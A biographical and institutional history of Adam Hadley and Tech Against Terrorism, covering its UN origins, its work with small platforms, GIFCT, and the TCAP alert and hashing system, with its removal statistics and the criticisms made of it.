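# Adam Hadley, founder and executive director of Tech Against Terrorism

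## Education, data science and the UN project of 2016

Adam Hadley is a British data scientist and consultant who runs two organisations in London. Tech Against Terrorism is a small non-profit that finds terrorist material online and alerts the companies that host it. QuantSpark is a consultancy that sells data analysis and AI to businesses and governments. He is publicly known for the non-profit, and in 2024 he received a CBE, a British state honour, for his work against terrorism online.

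Tech Against Terrorism's official profile of its founder, *Adam Hadley CBE*, describes the organisation as a public-private partnership and traces its origin to the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED). CTED is the expert body that supports the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, which the Council created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to monitor what states do against terrorism. The Council added CTED in 2004. CTED's experts assess and advise governments, but they cannot order a company to delete anything. Governments can list a group as terrorist and pass laws about it, but the posts, videos and files sit on servers that companies own, which is why there was interest in public bodies and private companies working together.

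By 2016 governments were most worried about material from Islamic State. The group had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was using social media to recruit from abroad, and had claimed the attacks in Paris in November 2015 and in Brussels in March 2016. Police could seldom reach the people who made its propaganda, because they worked in territory too dangerous for ordinary law enforcement. ICT4Peace's *Private Sector Engagement in Responding to the Use of the Internet*, the December 2016 report of the project that brought Hadley into the field, notes that governments therefore put pressure on the companies that carried the material. The European Union had already set up a unit at Europol, its police agency, in 2015 to find propaganda and refer it to the companies for removal.

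### Physics, Arabic and *Dabiq*

The main source for Hadley's early career is his July 2025 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point. He said he had studied physics, computer science, Arabic and Middle Eastern studies, and had worked in the public and private sectors, including at start-ups and consultancies. He did not name these employers.

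Other biographies add little. Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site on which QuantSpark has a page, credits him with master's degrees from Oxford and King's College London but gives neither the Oxford subject nor any dates. Neither the site nor Hadley links the Oxford degree to the physics, though the inference would be natural. The think tank RUSI's *Adam Hadley CBE* describes his present jobs and adds only that his academic background combined computer science with counter-terrorism to analyse terrorist propaganda. The account of his working life before 2016 therefore rests on about one sentence from Hadley himself.

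He has said more about King's, where he did a master's in Middle Eastern Studies and researched *Dabiq*, Islamic State's English-language online magazine. He wanted to know which parts of the Qur'an and the Hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) jihadists quoted and which they left out. He was particularly interested in abrogation, the doctrine in Islamic law that a later revelation can override an earlier one. A propagandist can use it to argue that a late verse about fighting cancels earlier verses about patience, then quote only the later verse and still claim to follow the text.

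Hadley approached the question with natural language processing, the use of software to analyse ordinary writing. A program can find each scriptural quotation in a magazine such as *Dabiq*, match it to its chapter and verse, and identify which passages recur and which never appear. Someone who knows the theology must then judge whether the pattern amounts to distortion. Hadley told the Combating Terrorism Center that the computing was "trivial" for someone with his training, but he did not detail his method or give his results.

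Published studies by other researchers show what such work involves. *Capitalizing on the Koran to Fuel Online Violent Radicalization* examined 700 references to the Qur'an across all 15 issues of *Dabiq* and sorted the chapters and verses by how they appeared in the magazine. It tested much the same suspicion as Hadley's, that Islamic State worked from a "cherry-picked" version of Islam. In *Natural Language Understanding and Multimodal Discourse Analysis for Interpreting Extremist Communications*, Wignell, Chai and colleagues (2018) tried language-processing models on articles from *Dabiq* and its sister magazine *Rumiyah*, and compared the articles with others found online by reverse image search. Scripture was only part of the magazine, however. *Mapping the Thematic Landscape of Dabiq Magazine*, a close reading of the first 13 issues, found a wider and more complex range of themes than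 commentators often supposed, and the mix changed over four phases.

Hadley says that an official working at the Security Council noticed the dissertation and that he was then invited to join a UN research project. He has described the King's work as a simple way to detect and understand Islamic State propaganda, which may be what interested the official. He does not name the official, and CTED's public notices about the project do not mention the dissertation, so this part of his account has no second source. The invitation is easier to believe because the project's report lists him as staff.

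### QuantSpark

In 2016 Hadley was also working as a freelance data scientist, applying statistics and what he calls basic AI techniques to commercial problems at a few London businesses. That work led to QuantSpark. He speaks of "bootstrapping" the company, which usually means building it without outside investors.

In the Combating Terrorism Center interview, the editors date QuantSpark to 2016. This is consistent with ICO's *QuantSpark Limited*, the company's entry on the register of the UK's data-protection regulator, which dates from 25 May 2017. Companies House's *ONLINE HARMS FOUNDATION*, an entry in the UK's official company register, lists both Hadley and QuantSpark Limited as directors of the Online Harms Foundation, the legal entity behind Tech Against Terrorism, since 2 November 2018. (British law lets one company be a director of another.) The two organisations are separate,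 as Hadley stresses, but the directorship formally ties them.

It is less clear whether he founded QuantSpark alone. His interviewer at West Point introduced him as its founder, but Welcome to the Jungle lists him as "CEO & Co-Founder" and still called him a co-founder in a 2026 job listing. RUSI and Tech Against Terrorism call him chief executive. "Co-founder" is hard to dismiss as a mistake, because it has stood for years on a page meant to recruit staff for the company, but nobody has named the other founder.

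QuantSpark is a fairly conventional consultancy. Its staff analyse large sets of data from a client's various systems and build software that helps the client's managers make decisions, for example about sales and marketing. The recruitment profile names the British and Australian governments and the investment firm Bain Capital as clients. According to QuantSpark's *Engagement Manager*, a job advertisement from late 2025, the company analyses for private equity firms how their holdings are performing, helps retailers with stock and prices, and builds AI systems that support investment decisions at asset managers. For British government departments, it predicts when equipment will need maintenance and automates routine processes. Applicants had to be eligible for security clearance. These are the company's own descriptions, written to attract staff, and they don't show how well the products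 work. The British government does list the firm as a supplier on its purchasing site, in Digital Marketplace's *QUANTSPARK LIMITED*.

The consultancy mattered to Hadley's other career mostly as a source of engineers. He says their nearly free help kept the non-profit going.

### The project with CTED and ICT4Peace

CTED and ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation led by the retired ambassador Daniel Stauffacher, jointly ran the research project that Hadley joined. CTED (2016) announced it alongside a Geneva conference on preventing violent extremism, held on 7 and 8 April 2016. People from Microsoft, Facebook, Google, Ask.FM and Kaspersky were present. The partners wanted to find out what technology companies were already doing about terrorists on their services, identify good practice, and eventually set up a forum where more companies could learn from it.

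The team gathered most of its evidence at meetings. After the opening meeting in Geneva, it held workshops in Zurich on 25 August, in Silicon Valley on 12 September (hosted by Microsoft) and in Kuala Lumpur on 3 November. About 45 people attended each. Across the series, participants came from Facebook, Google and Twitter, much smaller services such as the messaging app Wickr, banks, telephone companies, Europol, Interpol, and civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now. The rest of the evidence came from interviews and desk research.

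Hadley remembers the project as "a very small initiative funded by the government of Switzerland". The report lists five sponsors: the governments of Spain and Switzerland, and the companies Facebook, Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab. CTED's *Private-sector engagement crucial in responding to use of the Internet* (2016), a notice about the Kuala Lumpur workshop, lists the same five. Hadley may have been thinking of the project's first months or its largest backer. The corporate funding matters because the project set out to identify norms of voluntary self-regulation in the technology industry, and companies with a direct interest in keeping regulation voluntary helped pay for it. The team disclosed this at the front of the report, and the civil liberties groups at the workshops had their own reasons to distrust government orders. Still, the sponsorship is worth keeping in mind when reading the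 report's favorable account of an emerging voluntary framework.

Hadley had a modest role in the project, which Camino Kavanagh of ICT4Peace and Marc Porret of CTED directed. The report lists him as one of five researchers and associates. His later remark that he "grew this project into Tech Against Terrorism" refers to what happened afterwards.

The team found that terrorists used the internet mainly for propaganda, recruitment, moving money and passing on knowledge. People at the workshops worried about attacks on power grids and other vital systems, but in slides from the following month Hadley described the evidence for such a capability as limited. The large companies had rules against terrorist content and staff to enforce them. They had more trouble deciding who counted as a terrorist, and several used official sanctions lists. Microsoft used the UN's, while Facebook and Google used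 American ones. Hadley later took a similar approach at Tech Against Terrorism, whose alerts cover material from groups that the United States has designated.

When a police referral unit such as Europol's flags a video under a company's own terms of service, no court has found the video illegal, and the person who posted it may have nowhere to appeal. The team warned that this could lead to censorship outside the law, and asked governments to be open about their referrals and to stop pressing companies to rewrite their terms. It also admitted that nobody had good data on whether removing content, or answering it with counter-messages, prevented terrorism.

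### Small companies

The finding about small companies did the most to shape what Hadley did next. A large platform can pay for lawyers, a policy team, moderators and software that recognises banned material. A start-up that lets people share files or paste text may have only a handful of employees, none of whom would recognise an Islamic State publication. The report attributed the difficulty to a lack of money, staff and management time, and also to a lack of knowledge, because companies had few ways of telling one another what they had seen. In December 2016 four of the companies that needed help least, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, took a useful step by announcing that they would share hashes, digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos that would let each company recognise copies.

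The gap also mattered because people posting propaganda can move to small platforms if only the big ones get better at removing it. Hadley made this argument in 2025, when he said terrorists had scattered across many platforms because they were adapting, and took this partly as a sign that earlier removals had worked.

In 2016 the finding rested on what people had told the researchers. An analysis from April 2019, which appears on Tech Against Terrorism's author page for Hadley, added some numbers. The organisation examined more than 45,000 web addresses dating back to 2014, across more than 330 platforms, and concluded that Islamic State was heavily targeting the smaller ones. By then Hadley's organisation existed to help small platforms, so it was hardly neutral, and a count of links shows where supporters posted material rather than how many people saw it. Still, 330 platforms is far more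 than any group of big companies could cover.

### From recommendations to a plan

The team took its first findings to a special meeting of the Counter-Terrorism Committee in December 2016. On 31 January 2017 Hadley, by now speaking for ICT4Peace, presented the recommendations at a seminar in Geneva on violent extremism online. Hadley (2017), in *Private Sector Engagement in Responding to the Use of the Internet*, a set of slides with the same title as the report, listed eight:

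- build on existing policy initiatives and avoid duplicating them;
- strengthen dialogue about the emerging norms, with companies, governments and civil society all taking part;
- promote coordination between the various inter-governmental schemes;
- establish a global platform for sharing knowledge and building capacity;
- build capacity and raise awareness among companies, government agencies and civil society;
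- link online measures to prevention offline;
- support data-driven research into what works;
- promote critical thinking and digital literacy.

The list is broad, and much of it is generic. The proposal for a knowledge platform was more concrete. Hadley described a "one stop shop" where a company could find sample terms of service, sample legislation, the relevant international standards, research on the threat and staff training kits. A firm with no policy team can adapt sample terms in an afternoon, which makes them more useful to it than another conference. The team had also written in its report that capacity building should focus especially on small and medium-sized technology companies.

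CTED (2017) counted nine core recommendations rather than eight but did not list them. It reported that the partners would pursue two of them that year, a regular programme of workshops around the world and the knowledge platform. Stauffacher, not Hadley, took that plan to the Counter-Terrorism Committee in New York on 23 February.

Sources disagree about when Hadley's organisation was founded because the research project overlapped with the initiative that followed it. Tech Against Terrorism (2024) gives 2016 as the year he founded it, the year of the workshops and the report. *Adam Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism*, in the trade publication ITPro, gives 2017, when CTED and ICT4Peace launched the initiative under its present name.

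## Launching Tech Against Terrorism with UN backing, 2017–2019

On 29 March 2017 CTED and ICT4Peace named the second phase of their joint project Tech Against Terrorism and narrowed its purpose to helping start-ups and other small technology companies deal with terrorists on their services. ICT4Peace's press release that day, *Tech Against Terrorism launches to build bridges between technology companies and governments* (2017), identified Hadley as the initiative's leader and gave an ICT4Peace email address for him.

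The launch took place at RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and the internet, held in Brussels that week. A week earlier an attacker had killed five people in Westminster, and British ministers were demanding that technology companies do more. Amber Rudd, the Home Secretary, had mentioned JustPaste.it, a small site where anyone can post a page of text and share the link, as well as the largest companies. JustPaste.it joined the launch panel, along with Facebook, Microsoft, Europol's referral unit and the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and rights groups agree principles on free expression and privacy.

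ICT4Peace promised start-ups guidance, a place to discuss the harder questions, and contact with larger companies and governments. CTED described a more political aim in its notice *Launch of "Tech Against Terrorism"*, saying that the work should eventually lead to a framework of industry self-regulation in line with international law.

Three months later, on 26 June, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced their own body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). According to CTED (2017), the four companies planned to work together on technology, fund research, and join CTED and ICT4Peace in sharing knowledge with smaller companies. Hadley's project was therefore part of GIFCT's plans from the start.

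The British launch followed on 12 July at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. Hadley chaired the panel as project director. Tech Against Terrorism (2017) quoted him as saying that terrorists use "an overlapping ecosystem of services", and that a British police unit had reported material on 300 of them in the previous year. Mariusz Zurawek, who owned one of those services, JustPaste.it, said that governments all over the world were sending him removal requests in different formats and sometimes in languages he couldn't read. He had to work out which requests were lawful and where to get legal advice. Facebook's Erin Saltman said that machines "can't do nuance". Her company had specialists reviewing content around the clock.

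The biggest event was in San Francisco on 1 August. CTED (2017) announced it as the US launch of GIFCT, with Rudd and Elaine Duke of the US Department of Homeland Security attending. Tech Against Terrorism's *2017 Annual Report* lists the same event as both the initiative's own San Francisco launch and a GIFCT workshop, and records 107 attendees from 25 companies and various other bodies. Both descriptions are fair, since the four companies provided the new forum and CTED and ICT4Peace provided the event at which it was launched.

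### What UN backing meant

CTED officials opened meetings and sat on panels, and the annual report lists three of them in the 2017 team, alongside Hadley, four research analysts in London and Stauffacher at ICT4Peace. The money came from elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism thanked the governments of Switzerland, South Korea and Spain, and the companies Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Telefónica. Three of the four companies behind GIFCT, counting Google for YouTube, were therefore also funding its partner, Tech Against Terrorism. CTED's August notice also named Kaspersky Lab as a sponsor. Neither document gives amounts.

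Tech Against Terrorism launched in Brussels about two months before the Security Council adopted resolution 2354 in May 2017, so the resolution can't have created it, although CTED described the initiative as "pursuant to" the resolution. The resolution welcomed an international framework for countering terrorist propaganda, and that framework cites the initiative as an example of good practice. CTED already had authority to work with companies under resolution 2129, in which the Council directed it in 2013 to address the growing connection between terrorism and the internet.

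The Security Council gave more direct recognition on 21 December 2017, when it acknowledged the initiative by name in two resolutions, 2395 and 2396. ICT4Peace took this as recognition of its own work in launching the project with CTED. Few groups with a staff of five receive such praise from the Council, but it gave the project no power over companies.

Tech Against Terrorism went somewhat further in its publicity, writing in a set of slides from about 2018, *Helping the tech industry tackle terrorist exploitation of the internet*, that the Security Council had "mandated" it to work with start-ups. More accurately, CTED had a mandate and used the initiative to carry out part of it. The annual report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the UN or CTED. The UN connection probably helped most with introductions, since a start-up has more reason to answer an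 email from a UN-backed project than from an unknown group in London.

### The division of work with GIFCT

GIFCT's members kept responsibility for the engineering and ran the shared database of hashes, which held more than 88,000 by late 2018, according to CTED's *More support needed for smaller technology platforms to counter terrorist content* (2018). Tech Against Terrorism took on most of the contact with small companies. Between August and December 2017, it organised nine workshops with GIFCT, in San Francisco, Beirut, Dublin, New York, Washington, Paris, London, Jakarta and Brussels, and reached more than 65 platforms. GIFCT's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2018) gives a figure of more than 70 smaller companies by June 2018, but counts only six joint workshops.

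At most of the workshops, academics, prosecutors, officials and civil society groups presented their work in the morning. In the afternoon only the companies stayed, and they could talk more freely about their terms of service, how they moderated content, and what they told the public about it.

The companies wanted more than better ways to delete content. In Dublin, some warned that removals could create grievances and make terrorists look important, and suggested adding warning notices or placing material behind a login. Participants in Beirut did not want software to moderate on its own. Those in New York asked for sample terms of service suited to each type of technology, a glossary of extremist terms, and a very simple template for transparency reports, because they had little time to write them. The Jakarta group raised the issue of psychological strain on moderators.

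Hadley's team had some evidence that small services were the right target. The 2018 slides include a count by the researcher H. Nagata of 11,868 links in Islamic State's daily reports between 2014 and 2018. JustPaste.it accounted for 4,949 of them, or about two in five, and the top three sites for more than 70 percent. The count covers only one kind of propaganda, but it suggests that terrorists were not spread evenly over hundreds of services. CTED cited the initiative's research as having found more than 200 sites, but helping a handful of them could have affected most of the links in this sample.

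### The Knowledge Sharing Platform

The "one stop shop" that Hadley had proposed in January 2017, a website developed by QuantSpark, opened on 29 November at UN headquarters in New York. South Korea's mission to the UN hosted the event with CTED and ICT4Peace. Hadley demonstrated the website, and CTED then declared it launched.

The Knowledge Sharing Platform was a collection of reference material and forms. Companies could look up the groups and people on the UN sanctions list, read recommendations for their terms of service, and find guidance on moderation and transparency reports. The 2018 slides also show a glossary and separate assessment forms for four types of technology, much like those the companies in New York had asked for. The annual report described the November version more modestly than the ceremony had, as a "Proof of Concept".

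Tech Against Terrorism's *Official Launch of the Knowledge Sharing Platform at the United Nations* describes what companies from four industries said at the launch. Vimeo, a video site, and Etsy, an online marketplace, valued the lists of terrorist groups. Stripe, a payments company, said nobody should expect a start-up to get counter-terrorism checks perfectly right, since even large banks with far more staff don't. After School, an anonymous social network for teenagers, wanted ways to deal with terrorists without having to identify its users.

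A company that wanted to become a member first filled in a form about how terrorists might use its service, and then another about its defences. According to the annual report, it also had to:

- prohibit terrorist use in its terms of service;
- show that it could receive requests to remove content and act on them;
- commit to using new technology, including machine learning, and to placing counter-messages alongside content;
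- publish regular transparency reports;
- reach a minimum score on the assessments;
- agree to the Tech Against Terrorism Pledge.

In return it could display a badge, the Tech Against Terrorism Trustmark.

The pledge has six principles: freedom of expression, non-discrimination and diversity, privacy, transparency and accountability, remedy, and collaboration. Only collaboration is directly about keeping terrorists off a service. The other five commit a company to treating its users fairly while it does so, for example by letting people complain when it removes something by mistake. Hadley's team adapted the pledge from the Global Network Initiative's principles for what it called the very smallest companies. The team described the commitments as aspirations, which a company should meet as far as its size and resources allowed.

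### "A farce"

The sharpest public criticism came within a week, from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that presses technology companies to remove extremist material. In *The U.N.'s Knowledge Sharing Platform is a Farce*, which the project published on 5 December, its deputy director, Lara Pham (2017), argued that the platform let companies look responsible without having to change anything. She did not consider "quick surveys" and a voluntary pledge serious tools, and she argued that the badge amounted to a UN seal of approval that a company could show to investors and advertisers.

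Pham also objected to the principle of self-regulation, which several speakers in New York had endorsed. She saw no reason to trust companies that had been slow to act on harassment, terrorist material and Russian interference in elections, and wrote that no other industry would be allowed to regulate itself. That is an overstatement, since the press and advertisers in Britain largely do so, but governments do set binding safety or conduct rules for the industries she cited, which were cars, chemicals, oil and finance.

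Pham also objected that the platform's main materials were open only to member companies, so neither the public nor legislators could see what members had agreed to do. ICT4Peace (2017) had called the platform "freely accessible to all organisations seeking help and guidance". The annual report supports Pham on restricted access, because members got access only after completing the risk assessment. But it also printed the pledge and the membership conditions in full, which partly addresses her objection. The platform was later more open, at least to companies. In evidence to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, with figures from September 2022, Tech Against Terrorism described it as free and available to every online service.

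Gu Haiyan, general counsel of the Chinese social network Weibo, spoke at the launch about monitoring for posts that might endanger "national unity, national security, or ethnic unity". Human Rights Watch had criticised the same language in Chinese law as a means of obstructing foreign NGOs. This was a poor choice of speaker for a project that presented human rights as central to its work. Tech Against Terrorism's account of the day lists Weibo on the panel and summarises the remarks of Telefónica, Facebook and the European Commission, but not Weibo's.

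Hadley does not seem to have answered Pham directly, but his team's other documents make its reasons for the design fairly clear. Hundreds of government bodies were trying to deal with hundreds of companies, an inefficient arrangement described in the slides as a "many-to-many problem". The team doubted that traditional law could keep up with so many small services in so many countries, and it presented self-regulation as a complement to law. Heavy obligations would also have defeated the purpose, because the companies Hadley most wanted to reach had no staff to read them.

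This is a good defence of giving small companies free advice, but a weaker defence of the badge. The membership conditions were more demanding than Pham acknowledged, particularly the minimum score and regular transparency reports. But companies assessed themselves, the annual report describes no outside check on their answers, and the slides asked only for a commitment to *improve* transparency reporting. The team planned to measure its own success by counting the companies it met, those that rewrote their terms and those that joined, with a target of 50 members. None of these numbers would show whether terrorists were finding it harder to use the services.

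Governments were losing patience with voluntary measures anyway. In September 2018 the European Commission proposed that companies remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order or face fines of up to 4 percent of their global turnover. The proposal matched Pham's position on regulation, but it also gave small companies a new reason to want the kind of help Hadley offered.

### From ICT4Peace to Hadley's own foundation

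ICT4Peace ran Tech Against Terrorism throughout 2017 but no longer did by June 2019. Tech Against Terrorism (2019), a press release about a C$1 million grant from Canada, described the initiative as launched by CTED and "implemented by the UK-based NGO QuantSpark Foundation". In conference slides that September, Hadley (2019) used nearly the same words and gave his title as director.

The handover most likely happened around 2 November 2018, when the directors of what is now the Online Harms Foundation were appointed. A British company must have a director from the start, and Companies House records no resignations, so the company almost certainly did not exist before then.

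Nobody involved appears to have explained the change in public. ICT4Peace's review of 2018 didn't mention it or Tech Against Terrorism. There were plausible practical reasons for it. The staff were already in London, QuantSpark was building the software, and the project needed its own legal body to sign contracts and receive grants without going through a Swiss foundation. Canada's agreement, for example, was with the new company. Public Safety Canada's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP)*, a grant record from February 2020, gives the recipient's legal name as QuantSpark Foundation.

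It is also unclear when the name later changed. Public Safety Canada still used the old name when it amended the grant in November 2021, though it may have carried it over from the first agreement. Tech Against Terrorism was using "Online Harms Foundation" by the time it gave evidence to Ofcom, and Public Safety Canada's next agreement, *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP) Phase 2*, which began in April 2023, also used the new name. The change removed a source of confusion with Hadley's business, but the board stayed the same, and its only two members are Hadley and the company he runs. Tech Against Terrorism bases its claim to independence on its funding, which it says comes equally from democratic governments and the technology industry.

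Tech Against Terrorism began on 29 March 2017, although several of its documents give April. *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Combating Terrorism Center's 2025 interview with Hadley, gives 2016, as does the organisation itself, but that is the date of the research project. The evidence to Ofcom states that the Online Harms Foundation established the initiative in 2017, which cannot be right if the foundation dates from November 2018. The best single founding date is 2017, when the initiative began, though the company that now runs it dates from 2018.

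The title "founder" suits Hadley better for the independent organisation, which he set up and has led ever since, than for the 2017 initiative, which CTED and ICT4Peace created and put him in charge of. He was project director in 2017, and both institutions regarded the initiative as theirs. CTED called it "our TechAgainstTerrorism initiative" that August and "CTED-led" the following year, and ICT4Peace (2020) wrote that it had created the platform with CTED. A 2020 conference profile still gave Hadley's title as executive director, but by November 2021 Tech Against Terrorism's *Reader's Digest* (2021) was calling him "our founder".

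## Content alerts, GIFCT and government partners, 2019–2024

Until 2019 Hadley's team mostly gave advice, and each company had to find the terrorist material on its own service. A start-up could rewrite its terms of service and still not know that Islamic State was storing videos on its platform. In his September 2019 conference slides, Hadley described a "long tail" of services that terrorists were using. By then Canada had awarded his organisation a C$1 million grant to build a system that would find the material and tell companies where it was.

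The Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP) opened in November 2020. Before building it, the team asked technology companies, academics and civil society groups what they wanted. Researchers asked for coverage of the far right as well as jihadists. Others wanted companies to keep the final say over removals, and people from every sector worried about the mental health of anyone who had to view the material.

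### How TCAP works

Tech Against Terrorism's *Transparency Report* for the year to November 2022 describes the process most fully. Analysts start with channels they call beacons, often on messaging apps, where a group announces new propaganda. A post there may link to copies of the same video on many file-sharing sites, so the video stays available until every site has deleted it. The analysts follow these links, and software automatically copies posts from known channels and extracts the links.

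An analyst then checks that the item is official, meaning that a group on TCAP's list or its media arm produced it. The analyst considers the channel it came from and features such as branding. Material made by supporters doesn't qualify. For each item that passes, the analyst records the group, the platform and the web address, and notes any graphic violence or personal information.

TCAP stores a copy of the item with its hash. If the company has registered, TCAP emails the company the item's URL, the name of the group and any warning about the content. In 2022 these emails went out once a day, at 18:00 GMT. If the company hasn't registered, staff look for a contact and write to explain the system. The company decides what to do, and TCAP keeps checking whether the link still works.

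The hash lets other platforms recognise a copy without receiving the original. Suppose a program shrinks a picture to four squares and writes 1 for each light square and 0 for each dark one, giving 1011. Another platform with 1011 on its list can run the same calculation on every new upload and block any match. A slightly blurred copy would probably still give 1011. Many innocent pictures would too, so real systems need far longer codes. Engineers call this kind of code a perceptual hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so it catches only exact copies but almost never flags the wrong file.

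TCAP offers platforms both kinds. Hadley (2024), in *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2024*, counted more than 46,000 files in the archive and 182,000 hashes. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding Hash List Sizes* gives higher figures of 53,990 files and 213,512 hashes. Databases of child sexual abuse material often hold millions. The organisation attributes the difference partly to decades of law and investment in child protection, and partly to the nature of terrorist content, which groups release irregularly and which often needs context to judge. Platforms also can't use hashes to recognise new material, which matters more now that AI can produce many variants.

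### Alerts and removals

Tech Against Terrorism's *Transparency Report* (2022) covers TCAP's first year, and the next edition covers its second. For later periods, the organisation published *The Disruption Report* (2023), a quarterly update, and *Beyond 10,000 URLs*, which covers a month of intensive searching in late 2025.

| Period | Links submitted | Alerts sent | Platforms alerted | Offline when checked |
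|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 – November 2021 | 18,958 | 11,074 | 65 | 94% |
| December 2021 – November 2022 | 18,995 | 10,174 | 57 | 82% |
| April – June 2023 | 2,736 | 2,030 | 24 | 84% |
| 15 October – 15 November 2025 | 10,000 | 10,000 | not given | 74% |

In the first two years, only a little over half of the links led to an alert. Of the rest, some had already stopped working, some were on services that had not registered or had no known contact, and others were on terrorist-operated websites, where writing to the owner would be pointless.

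Two archiving sites account for much of the lower removal rate in the second year. They received 22 percent of the alerts, and less than half of the material in those alerts went offline. Without them, the rate would have been about 92 percent. File-sharing services, which received most of the alerts, removed 94 percent of the material reported to them.

"Offline" means only that a link no longer works. The company may have removed the item because of the alert or found it independently, or the link may have expired. When staff checked the first year's links in January 2022, 95 to 99 percent of those from the first eight months were offline, compared with 78 percent of those from the final month. Some links may therefore have gone offline over time regardless of the alerts. The organisation has not compared these rates with those for similar links that it found but did not report, so they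 are best read as an upper limit on the alerts' effect.

The 2025 figure isn't directly comparable. Analysts used simple keyword searches and found most of the material on social media and archiving platforms rather than on the small file-sharing sites that had dominated earlier. The searches showed that official propaganda was easy to find on large platforms, which have far less excuse than a start-up for hosting it. The team also concluded that there was "no maximum" to what it could find in a month, but one month of searching can't establish that.

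Hadley's own totals are higher than the published figures. In *Tackling Terrorism Online in 2022*, Hadley (2022) put removals at over 20,000, while the two annual reports imply about 18,700. In July 2025 he told the Combating Terrorism Center that his organisation had reported "hundreds of thousands of pieces of content". TCAP had sent about 34,000 alerts by the end of 2024, and in November 2024 the organisation called 10,000 in a month unprecedented. The published alerts don't support Hadley's number, though he may have been counting hashes or reports made by other routes.

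### The case for a high threshold

Critics of systems like TCAP worry mainly about mistakes, particularly when software decides. TCAP's human check is a reasonable safeguard. In the second year companies lodged 36 disputes, and staff corrected the record for 35 links. All the disputes were about whether an item was still online, not whether it was terrorist content. This is encouraging, but the person who posted an item can't dispute it there without access to TCAP, and a company without specialists has little reason to argue.

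Removal can also destroy evidence. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that platforms were deleting material that could help prove war crimes. TCAP's archive partly addresses this by keeping what the platforms delete, though outside researchers still had no access as of the second report. It also holds only material that TCAP covers, so it won't preserve a bystander's video of an atrocity. Hadley's team had dealt with a similar problem in April 2019, when it rebuilt Jihadology, an academic website that collects jihadist primary sources. GIFCT supported the work, which kept the sensitive material available to people with academic, government, journalistic or humanitarian email addresses.

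Democratic governments have listed many more jihadist groups than far-right ones as terrorist organisations, and only 170 of the links that analysts submitted in the first year were far-right. The number rose to 947 in the second year, partly because Tech Against Terrorism added manifestos and livestreams by individual attackers that New Zealand's censor had banned. This filled an obvious gap but loosened its criteria, because a lone attacker is not a designated organisation and a New Zealand ban doesn't bind a company elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism also chooses which listed groups to include, and it added Hamas and Hizballah only in 2024, although the United States had listed both since 1997.

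The remaining objection is that alerts are informal requests not backed by a court. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek coined the term "content cartels" for companies that make moderation decisions together without oversight. TCAP's alerts are advisory, much like Europol's referrals, which also leave the decision to the platform. Europol assessed 16,082 items as suitable for referral in 2023. A very small company might still hesitate to ignore an alert from a government-funded organisation with UN backing.

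Companies sometimes ignore the alerts. They removed only 8 percent of the reported material by James Mason, a neo-Nazi writer whom Canada lists as a terrorist entity. According to Automattic's *EU Terrorist Content Removal Orders*, a person reviews each report before the company takes down a WordPress.com site.

Hadley defended the narrow scope at the UN in October 2023, in reply to a question from Russia. He admitted that it left out much harmful content, but argued that there was so much official propaganda from designated groups that companies should deal with it first. He also warned that governments could use counter-terrorism as a political weapon, and asked them to be more open about what they tell platforms to remove. In 2025 he also argued that democracies that lower their standards give terrorists what they want.

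This is a strong argument for a small team, because branded propaganda is the easiest kind to verify. The drawback is weaker coverage, mainly of the far right, where supporters make much of the material without branding.

### GIFCT after 2017

GIFCT, the industry forum that Hadley's project had helped to launch, set conditions for membership. From 2018 Tech Against Terrorism helped applicants meet them through a free mentorship programme covering counter-terrorism policies, transparency and human rights. The programme had taken on 25 companies by the end of 2020. Tech Against Terrorism (2022) reported another 20 since the start of 2021, including eight social networks and two gaming platforms.

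Tech Against Terrorism (2020) announced on 1 May that it would chair a GIFCT working group on technical approaches, including the use of AI to identify terrorist content. GIFCT (2020) listed Hadley as the group's facilitator in the programme for a meeting later that year. He was the only facilitator from outside GIFCT's four founding companies, whose employees led the other five groups.

In July 2021 the group published Tech Against Terrorism's *Gap Analysis and Recommendations for deploying technical solutions*. Tech Against Terrorism later cited the paper's finding that small companies struggled even to install the moderation tools already available to them. The organisation was well placed to know this, but it was also recommending technical solutions while building one of its own.

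The mentorship work for GIFCT ended in 2024, after more than 50 platforms had taken part. Hadley gives no reason in his review of the year. GIFCT's *2025* reports the launch of an in-house advisory programme for current and prospective members, which replaced the main service that Tech Against Terrorism had provided. GIFCT (2026) counted 44 member companies that November.

The relationship since then looks more like ordinary cooperation. Hadley thanked GIFCT in his 2024 review and said he looked forward to working with it further. His organisation had also planned to add TCAP's hashes to GIFCT's shared database.

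### Governments and the Security Council

Canada has been TCAP's most important government partner. On 20 September 2022, Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced a second round of funding, worth up to C$1.9 million over three years, for more alerts and the archive. He made the announcement at a summit of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content that followed the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand.

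Australia supported the expansion of round-the-clock crisis response in 2024. A daily email is of little use while an attacker is broadcasting live, because copies can spread within minutes. Under a protocol from February 2022, staff who find a threat to life assess whether the person making it has the intent and the means to carry it out, and report serious threats to the British police. They can do this even if the person has no link to a listed group.

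The European Commission funded Tech Against Terrorism Europe, which Hadley's organisation ran with partners including Dublin City University, Ghent University, LMU Munich and Swansea University. The project, launched in 2023, helped small hosting services comply with the EU's regulation on terrorist content, which grew out of the Commission's 2018 proposal for removal within an hour. In 2024 it held workshops in Barcelona, Dublin and Berlin. Hadley did not say how much the European or Australian funding was in his UN statement or his 2024 review.

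The UN continued to recognise Tech Against Terrorism after the two Security Council resolutions of December 2017. The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee mentioned the organisation in its Delhi Declaration of 29 October 2022. Tech Against Terrorism also reports that a Council resolution called on Somalia's government to work with it against al-Shabaab. This was more practical than praise for the initiative, and al-Shabaab was a sensible target because only Islamic State was the subject of more alerts in TCAP's second year.

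### A small organisation and its funders

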